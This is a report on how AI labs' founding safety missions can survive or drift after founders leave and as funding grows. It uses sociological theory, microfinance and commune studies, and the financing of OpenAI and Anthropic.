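# How safety missions in AI labs survive founder departure and commercial growth

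## Founders, missions and how to tell whether a mission has survived

A safety mission is an artificial intelligence (AI) company's public purpose of making AI safe or making it benefit people at large. Three leading developers began with some version of one: DeepMind (founded in London in 2010 and now owned by Google), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). People in the field still call them labs because they began as small research groups, but each is now a very large business or part of one. Founders also leave, whether through retirement, disputes, death or new jobs. The practical question is what keeps a lab committed to its original mission once its founders no longer make the decisions.

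In this report, a mission survives if it still determines what the company does when following it requires sacrifice, even after the founders leave or the company grows. A company can keep its founding motto for a century without meeting this standard. This failure is usually called mission drift, a gradual move away from the founding purpose, often without anyone deciding to abandon it.

The labs offer little evidence about what happens after founders leave, because each still had a founder as chief executive in December 2026. Most of what we know about the later stages comes from religious orders, communes, charities, a few unusual companies and the early 20th-century work of the sociologist Max Weber.

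### Authority that depends on a person

The sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922, English translation 1947), distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's right to give orders. Under legal authority, also called rational or legal-rational, people obey impersonal rules, and they obey a person only within the powers those rules give the person's office. A tax inspector can demand a shopkeeper's accounts but has no say over the shopkeeper's holidays. Under traditional authority, people obey a chief whose position rests on long custom, which also limits what the chief may ask. Under charismatic authority, people obey out of devotion to one person whom they believe to have exceptional gifts.

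Weber took the word charisma, "gift of grace", from early Christian vocabulary and used it as a neutral term. He put prophets and war heroes in the same class as a man he thought might have been a swindler, because charisma in his sense depends only on how followers regard the leader. He described a purely charismatic group as having no salaries, careers, promotions, rulebook or precedents. The leader decides each case individually, and the disciples live on gifts or plunder and look down on earning a regular income.

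Charismatic authority is fragile even while the leader is present, because followers stop believing in a leader who fails for long, especially one who fails to benefit them. Swatos writes in *Routinization*, an encyclopedia entry on Weber's idea, that such authority cannot directly survive the loss of the leader. Weber went further, arguing that charisma exists in its pure form only while a movement is starting and must then turn into tradition, rules, or a mixture of the two.

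Weber called this change, in which personal authority becomes offices, rules, property and salaries, routinization. It happens because the followers want the community to continue, for both their ideals and their livelihoods. The leader's staff want this more strongly, and they also want a secure position and a normal family life. Weber argued that only a small circle of enthusiasts will ever devote their lives to a calling out of pure idealism. Most people will eventually make their living from it, and a movement that does not allow them to will fall apart. So the staff set entry tests for newcomers, divide the work into posts, and take control of the powers and incomes attached to those posts. Taxes, fees or some other dependable revenue replace irregular gifts. Weber listed six ways of finding a successor to the leader, but he thought succession was a smaller problem than turning a band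 of disciples into an administration that could handle everyday work.

Salaries and careers therefore hold a group together after its founder has gone, but they also give its members a reason to keep it going whether or not it still serves its purpose. Weber was explaining how authority lasts, and his account does not guarantee that the original aim lasts too. He did think that traces remain, chiefly in the standards of honour attached to office, which make a priest or a vassal feel bound by obligations that an employee would not feel.

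Talcott Parsons argued in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947) that what happens to a movement after its leader is gone depends partly on the content of its ideas. The Catholic Church could attach sacred authority to the office of priest because its doctrine already treated grace as separable from any particular person. By the same reasoning, a safety mission that staff can state and apply without asking the founder is more likely to survive the founder's departure than one that depends on the founder's judgment.

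Weber's theory fits a technology company only in part. The labs had employment contracts and bank accounts from the beginning, and Weber warned that his pure types seldom occur in pure form. He also argued from examples and never counted cases, so his theory identifies pressures to look for but not how often a purpose gives way to them. The closest match among the labs is OpenAI in its first years, when it relied on donations and said it had no need to earn a return.

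### What the three labs set out to do, and which founders remain

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The slogan had no safety clause, although Legg told an interviewer the following year that he ranked AI first among the century's risks. The present mission of Google DeepMind, as the lab has called itself since a merger in 2023, is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Hassabis is still chief executive. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and now runs AI at Microsoft. That leaves two founders of three, counting Legg, whose post as chief AGI scientist is on record to the end of 2025. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual term for AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

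OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Its press release, reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), said its goal was to develop AI in whatever way would do the most good for all people, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) named Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among OpenAI's wealthy backers.

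Eight of the eleven people usually listed as OpenAI's founders, including Musk and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had left by the end of 2024. Two still run the company. In August 2026 Altman was chief executive and Greg Brockman, the president, directed daily operations, according to *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter summary of reporting by The Verge. The third, Wojciech Zaremba, moved in March 2026 to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, to lead its work on what it calls AI resilience. Taylor (2026), the Foundation's chair, announced the appointment in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*.

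A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021 as what it called an AI safety and research company. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. The number of founders depends on the definition. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found a footnote about Mann on page 248 of the prospectus that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public. Mann has been there since the founding and is "often referred to as a co-founder", but he has no part in directing the founders' controlling vote. The seven who direct it are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. All seven were still at Anthropic in late October 2026, as was Mann, who was co-leading its experimental arm.

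In Weber's terms, the labs are at different points. None of Anthropic's voting founders has left, so its arrangements have not been tested without them. OpenAI has lost most of its founders, but in 2026 it became more dependent on Brockman, one of those who stayed. Parekh reports that his responsibilities grew each time another executive left, so growth does not steadily push founders aside.

A founder's presence does not prove that the mission is alive either, because a founder can change it as much as any successor can, and with more credibility. Brockman and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter regulation of AI. He reportedly withdrew his support after a backlash (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Someone who thinks fast development is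 how AI benefits humanity could see the original pledge as faithful to OpenAI's purpose, while someone who reads that purpose as caution would see the pledge as contrary to it.

### A little company law

Much of the argument about AI labs turns on four legal terms.

A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge for its work and run a surplus, but it must use that surplus for its stated purpose rather than pay it out as profit. In the United States, a state attorney general can intervene when a charity strays from its purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing OpenAI's plans before it reorganised in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a charitable organisation that controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and holds a significant stake in it.

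A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a company or nonprofit. It hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while managers handle daily operations. Directors formally have equal standing, but Parsons observed that one member of such a body tends to become at least first among equals.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with a public benefit named in the company's charter and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. No formula determines how much weight directors must give the public benefit. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs, while Google DeepMind is a unit inside an ordinary company.

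A voting share lets its holder vote on company matters, most importantly the election of directors. Each share usually carries one vote, so control goes to whoever has invested the most. A company can also issue a special class of shares with extra votes, so that control depends less on how much someone has invested. Anthropic's single Class F share is an extreme case, carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The seven co-founders hold it through their own company, the Founder LLC.

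### Four tests of survival

Since a motto, a board or a founder can outlast the purpose it was meant to protect, a judgment about survival needs several kinds of evidence. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Text: are the founding words still in force?
2. Power: who has the last word when the mission and revenue conflict?
3. Money: where does it go, and who would lose if the mission won?
4. Cost: has the organisation taken a costly decision for the mission's sake?

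Anyone can check whether a mission's wording has changed by comparing documents. In March 2026 Taylor said OpenAI's mission was to "ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Humanity is still the beneficiary, as in the 2015 announcement, but the phrase about financial return is gone, and so is the call for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Such a comparison is most useful for finding where to start asking questions, since a lab may change its wording after an honest change of mind or keep a text that nobody reads.

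Weber usefully defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their own will despite resistance. A committee with the right to stop a product has power in this sense only if managers would obey it even with customers waiting and a rival ahead. Legal documents establish who has that right, but how likely managers are to comply remains uncertain until someone resists.

A lab's spending and its financial dependence both help show whether its mission has survived. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes, and its support would include independent testing of AI models. This is a large charitable commitment, but it is mostly separate from making OpenAI's own products safer, and its significance depends on what the business spends elsewhere. Weber's account of staff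 interests helps explain why dependence matters. If employees hold shares, and lenders and investors expect a return, many people lose personally whenever the mission prevails over sales. They may accept that loss, but they are less likely to do so than when there was little to lose.

Of the four tests, whether the organisation has given something up for its mission comes closest to the definition of survival. The other three mainly show whether it still could. The sacrifice may be revenue, time, a contract or competitive position, but it must be something the organisation could have had, and the mission must be the reason for giving it up. A company that withdraws a product under threat of a lawsuit doesn't meet this test, because the legal threat is enough to explain the decision. Motives are usually mixed, since a reputation for caution can win customers. Some of the evidence also never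 surfaces, because a lab that drops a dangerous project may tell no one. A record with no such sacrifices is therefore ambiguous, since the lab may have put other goals first every time, or no real conflict may have arisen.

Larkfield, an invented company, shows how the tests can give different results. Its charter forbids it to release an AI model until outside testers have finished their work. After the founders retire, their successors reprint the charter in every annual report, and each new employee signs a copy. In the ninth year, a competitor announces a launch date. Larkfield's testers want six more weeks, and the head of sales says waiting would cost $300 million. After discussing it for an afternoon, the board concludes that the testers have finished in substance, and that Larkfield can do nothing for safety if it falls behind. It releases the model that Friday, before the testers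 have completed their work.

Larkfield passes the test of text, because nobody altered the charter, and arguably the test of power, because the directors were free to wait. It fails the test of cost. The board's reasoning had some merit, since a safety-minded company that goes bankrupt loses its influence. Such cases are therefore hard to judge one at a time, and a run of decisions is more telling. If the board chooses release every time in order to stay competitive, whatever the testers have found, the mission has stopped affecting the outcome, though the directors may sincerely believe otherwise.

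### Two limits on borrowed evidence

Organisations that last leave archives, official histories and former members to interview, while those that collapse after eighteen months often leave little more than a lease and some letters. This skews research on why organisations survive. If 90 of 100 new communities write a founding charter, and one in ten survives with or without one, about nine of the ten survivors will have a charter. A historian who studies only the survivors may then credit the charter, even though it made no difference. Avoiding this error requires counting the charters of the communities that failed as well. Weber's illustrations of succession have the same weakness, because he drew them from the papacy, the Roman magistrates and the Dalai Lamas, all institutions that lasted for centuries.

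The other limit is that the older organizations differ from AI labs in scale and speed. A commune may have a few dozen members and a farm, and a charity may own a hospital. A leading AI lab needs billions of dollars for computing equipment, competes with rivals that release new models every few months, and can change its character within a few years. Anthropic was less than six years old at the end of 2026. Weber argued that the more a movement's members depend on a money economy, the harder everyday needs press on them and the faster the movement settles into routine. If that holds for companies, the older cases probably understate how quickly the pressure builds on a lab, though they may still be a fair guide to where it falls.

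## How growth and outside money displace a founding purpose

Mission drift tends to follow a recognisable sequence. Pursuing a purpose costs money, and funders ask for things in return. The organisation hires specialists who are good at delivering those things. After some years, the specialists run much of the organisation and judge it by the results they know how to produce. Sociologists worked out this sequence between 1911 and the 1970s, mostly from single cases, so their evidence is better for explaining how drift happens than for estimating how often it does.

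### What funders get in return

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the theory of resource dependence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Every organisation needs things it cannot produce itself, and whoever supplies them gains influence over it. The influence is greater when the organisation needs the resource badly, when the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and when there are few other suppliers. A charity with a thousand small donors can ignore any one of them, but the director of a charity that gets 60% of its budget from one foundation will think about the foundation's likely reaction before every large decision, even if the foundation never gives an instruction. DeepMind is the extreme case among the labs, because Google has supplied its money and computers since buying it in 2014.

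Outside money also changes who has power inside an organisation. Salancik and Pfeffer studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois in 1974 and found that those with more outside grants had more power. The powerful departments got more of the university's general budget than their teaching load would explain, so the grants also affected how the university used its unrestricted money. This was a correlation at one university, but if it holds for companies, an AI lab's sales division will gain a say over hiring and computing time, even on questions that no customer cares about.

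Philip Selznick described a bargain of this kind in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, produce cheap electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. The agency needed local support, so it ran its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges, whose agents were close to the better-off farmers. Selznick, who did fieldwork there during the Second World War, found that the programme did little for tenant farmers and Black farmers. The TVA's farm specialists also sided against other federal agencies that were trying to help the rural poor. In return, the colleges and their allies defended the TVA politically, which protected its electricity programme.

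Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation protects itself by bringing a possible opponent into its decisions. The managers could reasonably say they had given up a lesser goal to save a greater one. The people who lost out had nothing to offer the agency, and future generations are in the same position with an AI lab.

### Specialists and their measures of success

Robert Michels's *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties* (1911), is the earliest full account of how growth displaces a founding purpose. Michels was a protégé of Max Weber and a disappointed member of the German Social Democratic Party, the largest socialist party of its time. He accepted that workers needed an organisation because they were too weak to win anything individually. But thousands of members cannot negotiate with an employer or draft a law, so they have to delegate.

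Early labor organizations closely controlled their delegates. Some English trade unions chose them by lot, and an Italian farm workers' league required its representative to get every member's signature before opening talks. These methods fell out of use as the work became more complicated and salaried officials replaced members who had kept their ordinary jobs.

Socialism had become a career for most students at the school for future officials that the party had run in Berlin since 1906. Michels reported that of the 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 got posts in it as soon as the course ended. The other 40 went back to manual labour, and Michels observed that students who missed out on a post tended to resent the party afterwards.

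*Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy* (Drochon, 2020) explains how this altered the party's aims. Officials who depended on the party for a living came to put its survival ahead of its purpose, though they meant well. Michels later used the same reasoning to explain why Europe's socialist parties failed to oppose the First World War. Their existence depended on the national state, so they could not risk resisting it.

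Michels summed up his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", or rule by a few. He called this a law, which claims too much. In a letter of December 1910, Weber told him that powerful leaders can be revolutionary and that leaders may be more radical than their followers. Drochon notes that the party's members may also have wanted better living conditions more than a revolution, in which case the cautious officials were representing them fairly well. Accusing a lab of drift raises the same difficulty, because employees who joined in 2025 may never have shared the founders' written purpose.

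In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), Robert Merton argued that large organisations need staff who follow rules reliably, so they train and reward people for doing so. In time, staff come to value the rules in themselves, even over the goals the rules were meant to serve. Merton called this the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials refused Balchen US citizenship because he had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence by going to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

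In an AI company, the obvious measures to replace the founding purpose are revenue, user numbers and scores on capability tests. A safety department can also displace its own goal if it starts counting finished evaluations and stops asking whether they would catch a dangerous model. Merton's paper contains only arguments and examples, so it doesn't show how long such a change takes or how many organisations avoid it.

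### Movements that went the other way

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966) that Weber and Michels had described only one of several paths. Some movements grow more cautious as they acquire offices and salaries, while others split, merge with allies, disappear or become more radical.

In Zald and Ash's account, which path a movement takes depends on where its support comes from and how it chooses its members. A group that admits almost anyone and asks little of them has to follow public opinion or lose members. A group with strict entry requirements is less exposed to this pressure, because its members have committed themselves to the cause and have fewer competing loyalties. Zald and Ash also gave weight to the leaders' commitment and to rival groups, which can push a movement towards the centre or away from it.

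They proposed hypotheses, with examples, but did not test them on a sample. Still, they showed that growth alone does not determine what happens to a purpose. By their reasoning, a lab with a small staff chosen for their concern about AI risk should resist pressure better than one that hires thousands of people in a few years and sells to the public. The founding of Anthropic by people who had left OpenAI is an example of the splits they described.

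### A measured case: small loans to the poor

Microfinance means making very small loans to people ordinary banks refuse. It began largely as charity and later attracted investors, which gives researchers a rare chance to measure mission drift across many organisations at once.

Compartamos, a Mexican lender, is the best-known case. It started as a charity in 1990, became a for-profit finance company in 2000 and obtained a banking licence in 2006. In April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of the shares to the public for more than $450 million. Richard Rosenberg examined the sale that year in *CGAP Reflections on the Compartamos Initial Public Offering*, written for a microfinance policy group based at the World Bank. Borrowers were paying more than 80% annual interest before tax. All the money from the sale went to the existing shareholders, who included development organisations, the original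 charity and private individuals, and none went into new loans.

Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, saw this as a return to the moneylending that microfinance was supposed to replace. Compartamos's defenders pointed out that it had grown from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006, and that its profits had paid for the growth. Both sides had their facts right, but they disagreed about whether the mission was to reach as many poor people as possible or to leave them better off.

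Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm looked beyond this one lender in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010). They used rating agencies' reports on several hundred microfinance lenders in dozens of countries over 11 years. Their main indicator was average loan size, since poorer customers usually borrow less. They also checked whether lenders were moving from group to individual loans and from the countryside to cities.

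They found no general drift. The average loan had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not shifted towards individual or urban customers. But lenders with higher profits per customer or higher costs tended to make larger loans. Profit therefore did push lenders towards larger loans, and they could offset this by keeping costs low enough to make small loans profitable.

The study is limited because lenders that seek a rating are probably better run than those that don't, and average loan size can rise because existing customers have prospered. It is still a better guide than Compartamos to what commercial money usually does, and its result is milder than Michels would have predicted. AI labs may be in a worse position than these lenders because their work is hard to do cheaply.

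### OpenAI's money from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI went through the early steps of the sequence in under four years. Its backers pledged $1 billion in 2015. By OpenAI's later account, the nonprofit received roughly $130 million in donations, of which Musk gave $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That would have funded a respectable research institute for years, but the founders had come to believe that progress depended on computing power. OpenAI wrote in its announcement *OpenAI LP* (March 2019) that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, much more than donors had given.

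OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their stake. Anything above that would belong to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the company. Investors signed a statement accepting that the mission might cost them part or all of their money. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

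OpenAI capped the first round of investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. The table compares the 100-times cap with a cap of nine times, the highest whole number that fits Altman's remark.

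| Total return on a $10 million stake | Investor's share, 100-times cap | Nonprofit's share, 100-times cap | Investor's share, nine-times cap | Nonprofit's share, nine-times cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $90 million | $910 million |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $90 million | $1.41 billion |

Until an investor's stake in OpenAI reached its cap, the nonprofit received nothing from it, and the investor wanted more profit just as any other shareholder would. A first-round investor who had made five times their money could still hope for another 95 times. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, but it did little to protect a decision to delay a product, so the board had to provide that protection.

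In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was working only on new technology, not on commercial products. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling the technology OpenAI developed. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 language model in June 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2023, Microsoft had committed a total of about $13 billion.

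In October 2024 OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to news reports at the time, these investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure within two years. Funders' conditions usually concern products or budgets, but this one concerned the legal arrangement that OpenAI had designed to protect its mission from investors. OpenAI removed the profit caps when it reorganised in 2025. Its managers may well have wanted the change anyway, so the condition does not prove that investors forced it. Still, it illustrates resource dependence, because by then OpenAI could hardly have returned the money and carried on as before.

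### Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders

Anthropic's dependence on its investors is documented in unusual detail because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the main holders of one class of non-voting shares as "strategic business partners". Many of them also sell Anthropic the computing power it runs on.

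*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic must spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft over periods of up to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. The three contracts make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion in computing and infrastructure it has signed for. From July to September 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion, or about 58% of its revenue.

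Some of the companies Anthropic pays also fund it. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments from 2023 (Fortune, 2026), and both Amazon and Google have since invested more. They have promised further sums on conditions that Zinner (2026) describes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, will lend it up to $42 billion at 9% interest. Anthropic can use this credit only to pay the rent it owes Broadcom, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the shareholdings after the public offering.

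| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to buy | Shares in Anthropic | Further finance, and what it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion of computing by July 2033 | 13.4% | Up to $10 billion; revenue targets and certain computing contracts |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion of computing by April 2036 | 14.6% | Up to $15 billion in steps; computing capacity milestones |
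| Broadcom | A lease of chips | About $1 billion, bought in November 2026 | Up to $42 billion; only for rent on the leased chips |

Pfeffer and Salancik's three conditions apply only partly to Anthropic. It cannot work without computing power, and very few companies can supply enough. But it buys from several competing suppliers, as the theory would advise, and they need Anthropic too. Sean calculates that Anthropic's contract equals about 19% of the future business on the books of Amazon's cloud division. The suppliers' shares also carry no general vote, so they cannot use them to choose directors.

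Their influence is more likely to come through the contracts. The conditions in the table reward Anthropic for earning revenue and taking on computing capacity. If Anthropic held back a new model for six months of safety testing and revenue fell short, Google could defer part of its financing, even if no one at Google had a view on the tests. Outsiders cannot tell how likely that is, because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

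Anthropic could also afford a delay for some time. About $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due in the year after September 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the start of that year, and Zinner reports that the share sale added about $117 billion. Together, these would cover about three and a half years of payments at the same rate, even with no revenue. A pause of a few months would therefore not bankrupt the company, although it could lose customers and future financing.

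Public shareholders add a different pressure. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the share price will react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors will then have reason to press the company. A fall in the price will also affect Anthropic's employees, who hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares.

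### Is frontier scale a means or a substitute?

The labs reply that a safety mission needs scale. OpenAI argued in 2019 that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so a small nonprofit could not build safe AGI or share its benefits. In an essay quoted by NPR, Amodei argues that if careful developers refuse to build the technology, people lose its benefits or authoritarian governments get it first, and that Anthropic can show other companies that caution and commercial success go together. Another argument is that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study it.

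The argument that a lab can do nothing for safety unless it leads the field is serious, and parts of it are surely right. It also closely resembles one that Michels heard from German socialists. They reasoned that the party was the only means of achieving socialism, so whatever strengthened the party served socialism. By that reasoning, no amount of growth could count as a departure from the purpose. A lab that relies on this argument is open to the same error, because the argument justifies every expansion equally well.

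If scale is only a means, a lab should be able to say how much scale it needs. It could name the safety research that requires its largest model and do the rest on smaller ones. Outsiders would want to know what share of the lab's computing power goes to the research that needs the largest model, and whether that share holds steady as revenue grows. A lab whose revenue rises tenfold while its safety work only doubles is using most of its growth for something else. The share would be as crude a measure as average loan size is in microfinance, but it would let people compare labs and years. No lab publishes it in a form that allows such comparisons.

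Financing contracts are also evidence of whether a lab expected to put safety first, because a lab that did would want a clause protecting its funding when it delays a release for safety reasons. The rules for managers' bonuses and promotions matter too, since Merton's theory predicts that people will pursue whatever the organisation rewards. If nobody's pay or career improves when a test stops a launch, staff will learn to treat testing as an obstacle.

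The claim about influence is harder to check. A leading lab may persuade rivals to adopt better safeguards, but it may also frighten them into moving faster. Crediting the lab with influence would require finding safeguards that rivals adopted because of its example and weighing them against how much it sped up the race.

Anthropic has made a promise that observers can test against its conduct. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Under these two positions, Anthropic would act differently if a rival released a stronger model while Anthropic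 was still testing its own. If Anthropic finishes the tests and loses customers as a result, Amodei's account of the company's growth will be much easier to believe.

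## What communes show about sacrifice, ritual and lasting commitment

Amodei's promise to resist commercial pressure concerns sacrifices that Anthropic may have to make later, whereas nineteenth-century American communes required new members to give up property, privacy and sometimes marriage when they joined. A few of these communes outlived their founders by generations. Schwartz (1974), in *19th century American utopias as destratification experiments*, counts more than 100 of them, involving over 100,000 people, and few lasted more than a decade. Because so many failed, researchers can compare them with the survivors to see what the survivors did differently.

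### Kanter's three kinds of commitment

The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter gave the best-known answer in *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), which distinguished three kinds of commitment. Continuance commitment keeps people in a group because staying seems worth more to them than leaving. Cohesion commitment is emotional attachment to the other members. Control commitment means people accept the group's rules as right and follow them willingly. An employee who dislikes her colleagues and ignores the company's values, but stays for a bonus, has only continuance commitment.

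Two processes build each kind of commitment. One loosens a person's ties to the alternatives, and the other strengthens their ties to the group. Kanter called the practices behind these processes commitment mechanisms.

| Process | Kind of commitment | What the member does | A practice from one community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Continuance | Gives something up as the price of belonging | The Harmony Society, in Pennsylvania and Indiana, practised celibacy |
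| Investment | Continuance | Puts in resources that are hard to recover | Shakers signed their property over to the community |
| Renunciation | Cohesion | Gives up relationships that compete with the group | Oneida, in New York, replaced couples with "complex marriage" of all to all |
| Communion | Cohesion | Shares work, meals and ritual | Amana's villagers, in Iowa, ate in communal kitchens and held about eleven services a week |
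| Mortification | Control | Submits private faults to the group's judgment | Oneida's members sat in silence while others criticised their character |
| Surrender | Control | Accepts a higher authority as the source of meaning | Shakers signed a covenant of obedience to their church's order and government |

Kanter expanded the theory in her book *Commitment and Community* (1972), where she renamed surrender "transcendence". She explained the effect of sacrifice psychologically, arguing that people who have given up a lot for something persuade themselves that it was worth it. An experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) supports this explanation. They made some women students read embarrassing passages aloud before joining a discussion group, then let them hear a deliberately dull discussion. These students rated the discussion more highly than students who had got in easily.

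Investment relies less on psychology to keep members. According to Schwartz, a Shaker who left could take back the property he had brought but could not claim interest on it or payment for his work. After 20 years, most of what he had put in was labour, and he would get nothing for it if he left.

Kanter cared more about a rule's effect than its content. For example, Shaker celibacy and Oneida's complex marriage, though seemingly opposite, both stopped members from forming couples whose loyalty to each other might exceed their loyalty to the community.

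### Thirty communities and a 25-year line

Kanter compared 30 American communities founded between 1780 and 1860. She called a community successful if it lasted at least 25 years, roughly a generation. Nine of the 30 met that standard.

The successful communities were much more likely to use practices that separated members from outsiders. Among them, 57% had special terms for outsiders, while none of the unsuccessful ones did. In 63% of the successful communities, members spent more than two-thirds of the day with the group, compared with 23% of the unsuccessful ones. All the successful communities held regular meetings, and they were more likely to screen recruits, put them on probation and require a vow.

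These percentages come from very few cases. There were only nine successful communities, so 57% must mean four out of seven, with no information on the other two. If one more of the seven had had a word for outsiders, the figure would have risen by 14 percentage points.

A larger problem is that all nine were religious, as *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) points out. Kanter played down religion, but her comparison cannot show whether the practices would have worked without religious belief, and an AI lab would have to use them without it.

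### Why religious communes lasted longer

Religious communes lasted much longer than secular ones. In figures from 1905 that Schwartz cites, the religious communities of the century lasted 24 years on average and the secular ones less than four. The anthropologist Richard Sosis examined 200 American communes in a paper published in 2000. Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes and 6% of the secular ones were still going.

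In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) then asked whether strict demands explained the difference. They recorded the constraints and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century communes imposed, such as bans on alcohol, rules about clothing and limits on contact with outsiders. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. Religious communes with more demands lasted longer, but the number of demands made no difference to how long secular communes survived.

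Sosis and Bressler tested the theory of costly signals. Every commune depends on shared work, and each member gains by letting others do it. Communes want to admit only people who will do their share, but lazy applicants can make that promise as convincingly as anyone else. According to the theory, a burdensome requirement helps screen applicants if sincere people find it easier to bear than freeloaders do.

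Suppose membership is worth $10,000 a year to anyone who joins. The commune forbids drink and outside friendships, which costs a sincere member $4,000 a year in lost enjoyment and a freeloader $15,000. The sincere applicant still gains $6,000 and joins, while the freeloader would lose $5,000 and stays away. The rule separates the two only if the value of membership lies between their costs. If the freeloader's cost were $8,000, both would join, and the rule would make every member worse off without keeping anyone out.

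The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992) added a second effect in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, which modelled a religious group as a club whose members benefit from one another's participation. Odd clothes or dietary rules put off the half-hearted and make life outside the group less rewarding for those who stay, so members put more of their time into the group. Rational people could therefore prefer a group with strange restrictions.

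Kanter thought that sacrifice changed the people who made it, whereas the signalling argument holds even if sacrifice only separates committed people from uncommitted ones. An organisation that relies on this sorting has to repeat it with every new recruit, because strict demands on the founding generation don't screen people hired ten years later.

Sosis addressed part of the question of why demands failed to help secular communes in *Why aren't we all hutterites?* (2003), where he asked how people bring themselves to accept the immediate burdens of ritual. Belief makes those burdens feel lighter. A believer who thinks God forbids coffee doesn't expect the rule to improve the harvest, but a socialist who gives up coffee for the good of the commune can reasonably ask what good it does. If nobody has an answer, the rule becomes an irritation.

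The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, whose argument Bader and colleagues summarise, pointed to the timing of the rewards that communes promised. Religious communes promised a reward after death, which a bad year on the farm could not disprove, while secular communes promised a better life on earth, and members could see whether they had it.

Some evidence suggests that sacrifice can work without the sacred. In a laboratory experiment on groups that people join by accepting unproductive costs, Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues found that sacrifice increased cooperation and left individuals better off, even though members shared no belief or identity. The experiment cleanly tests sorting, but only over a short period. A commune has to keep its members making sacrifices for decades, which secular communes failed to do.

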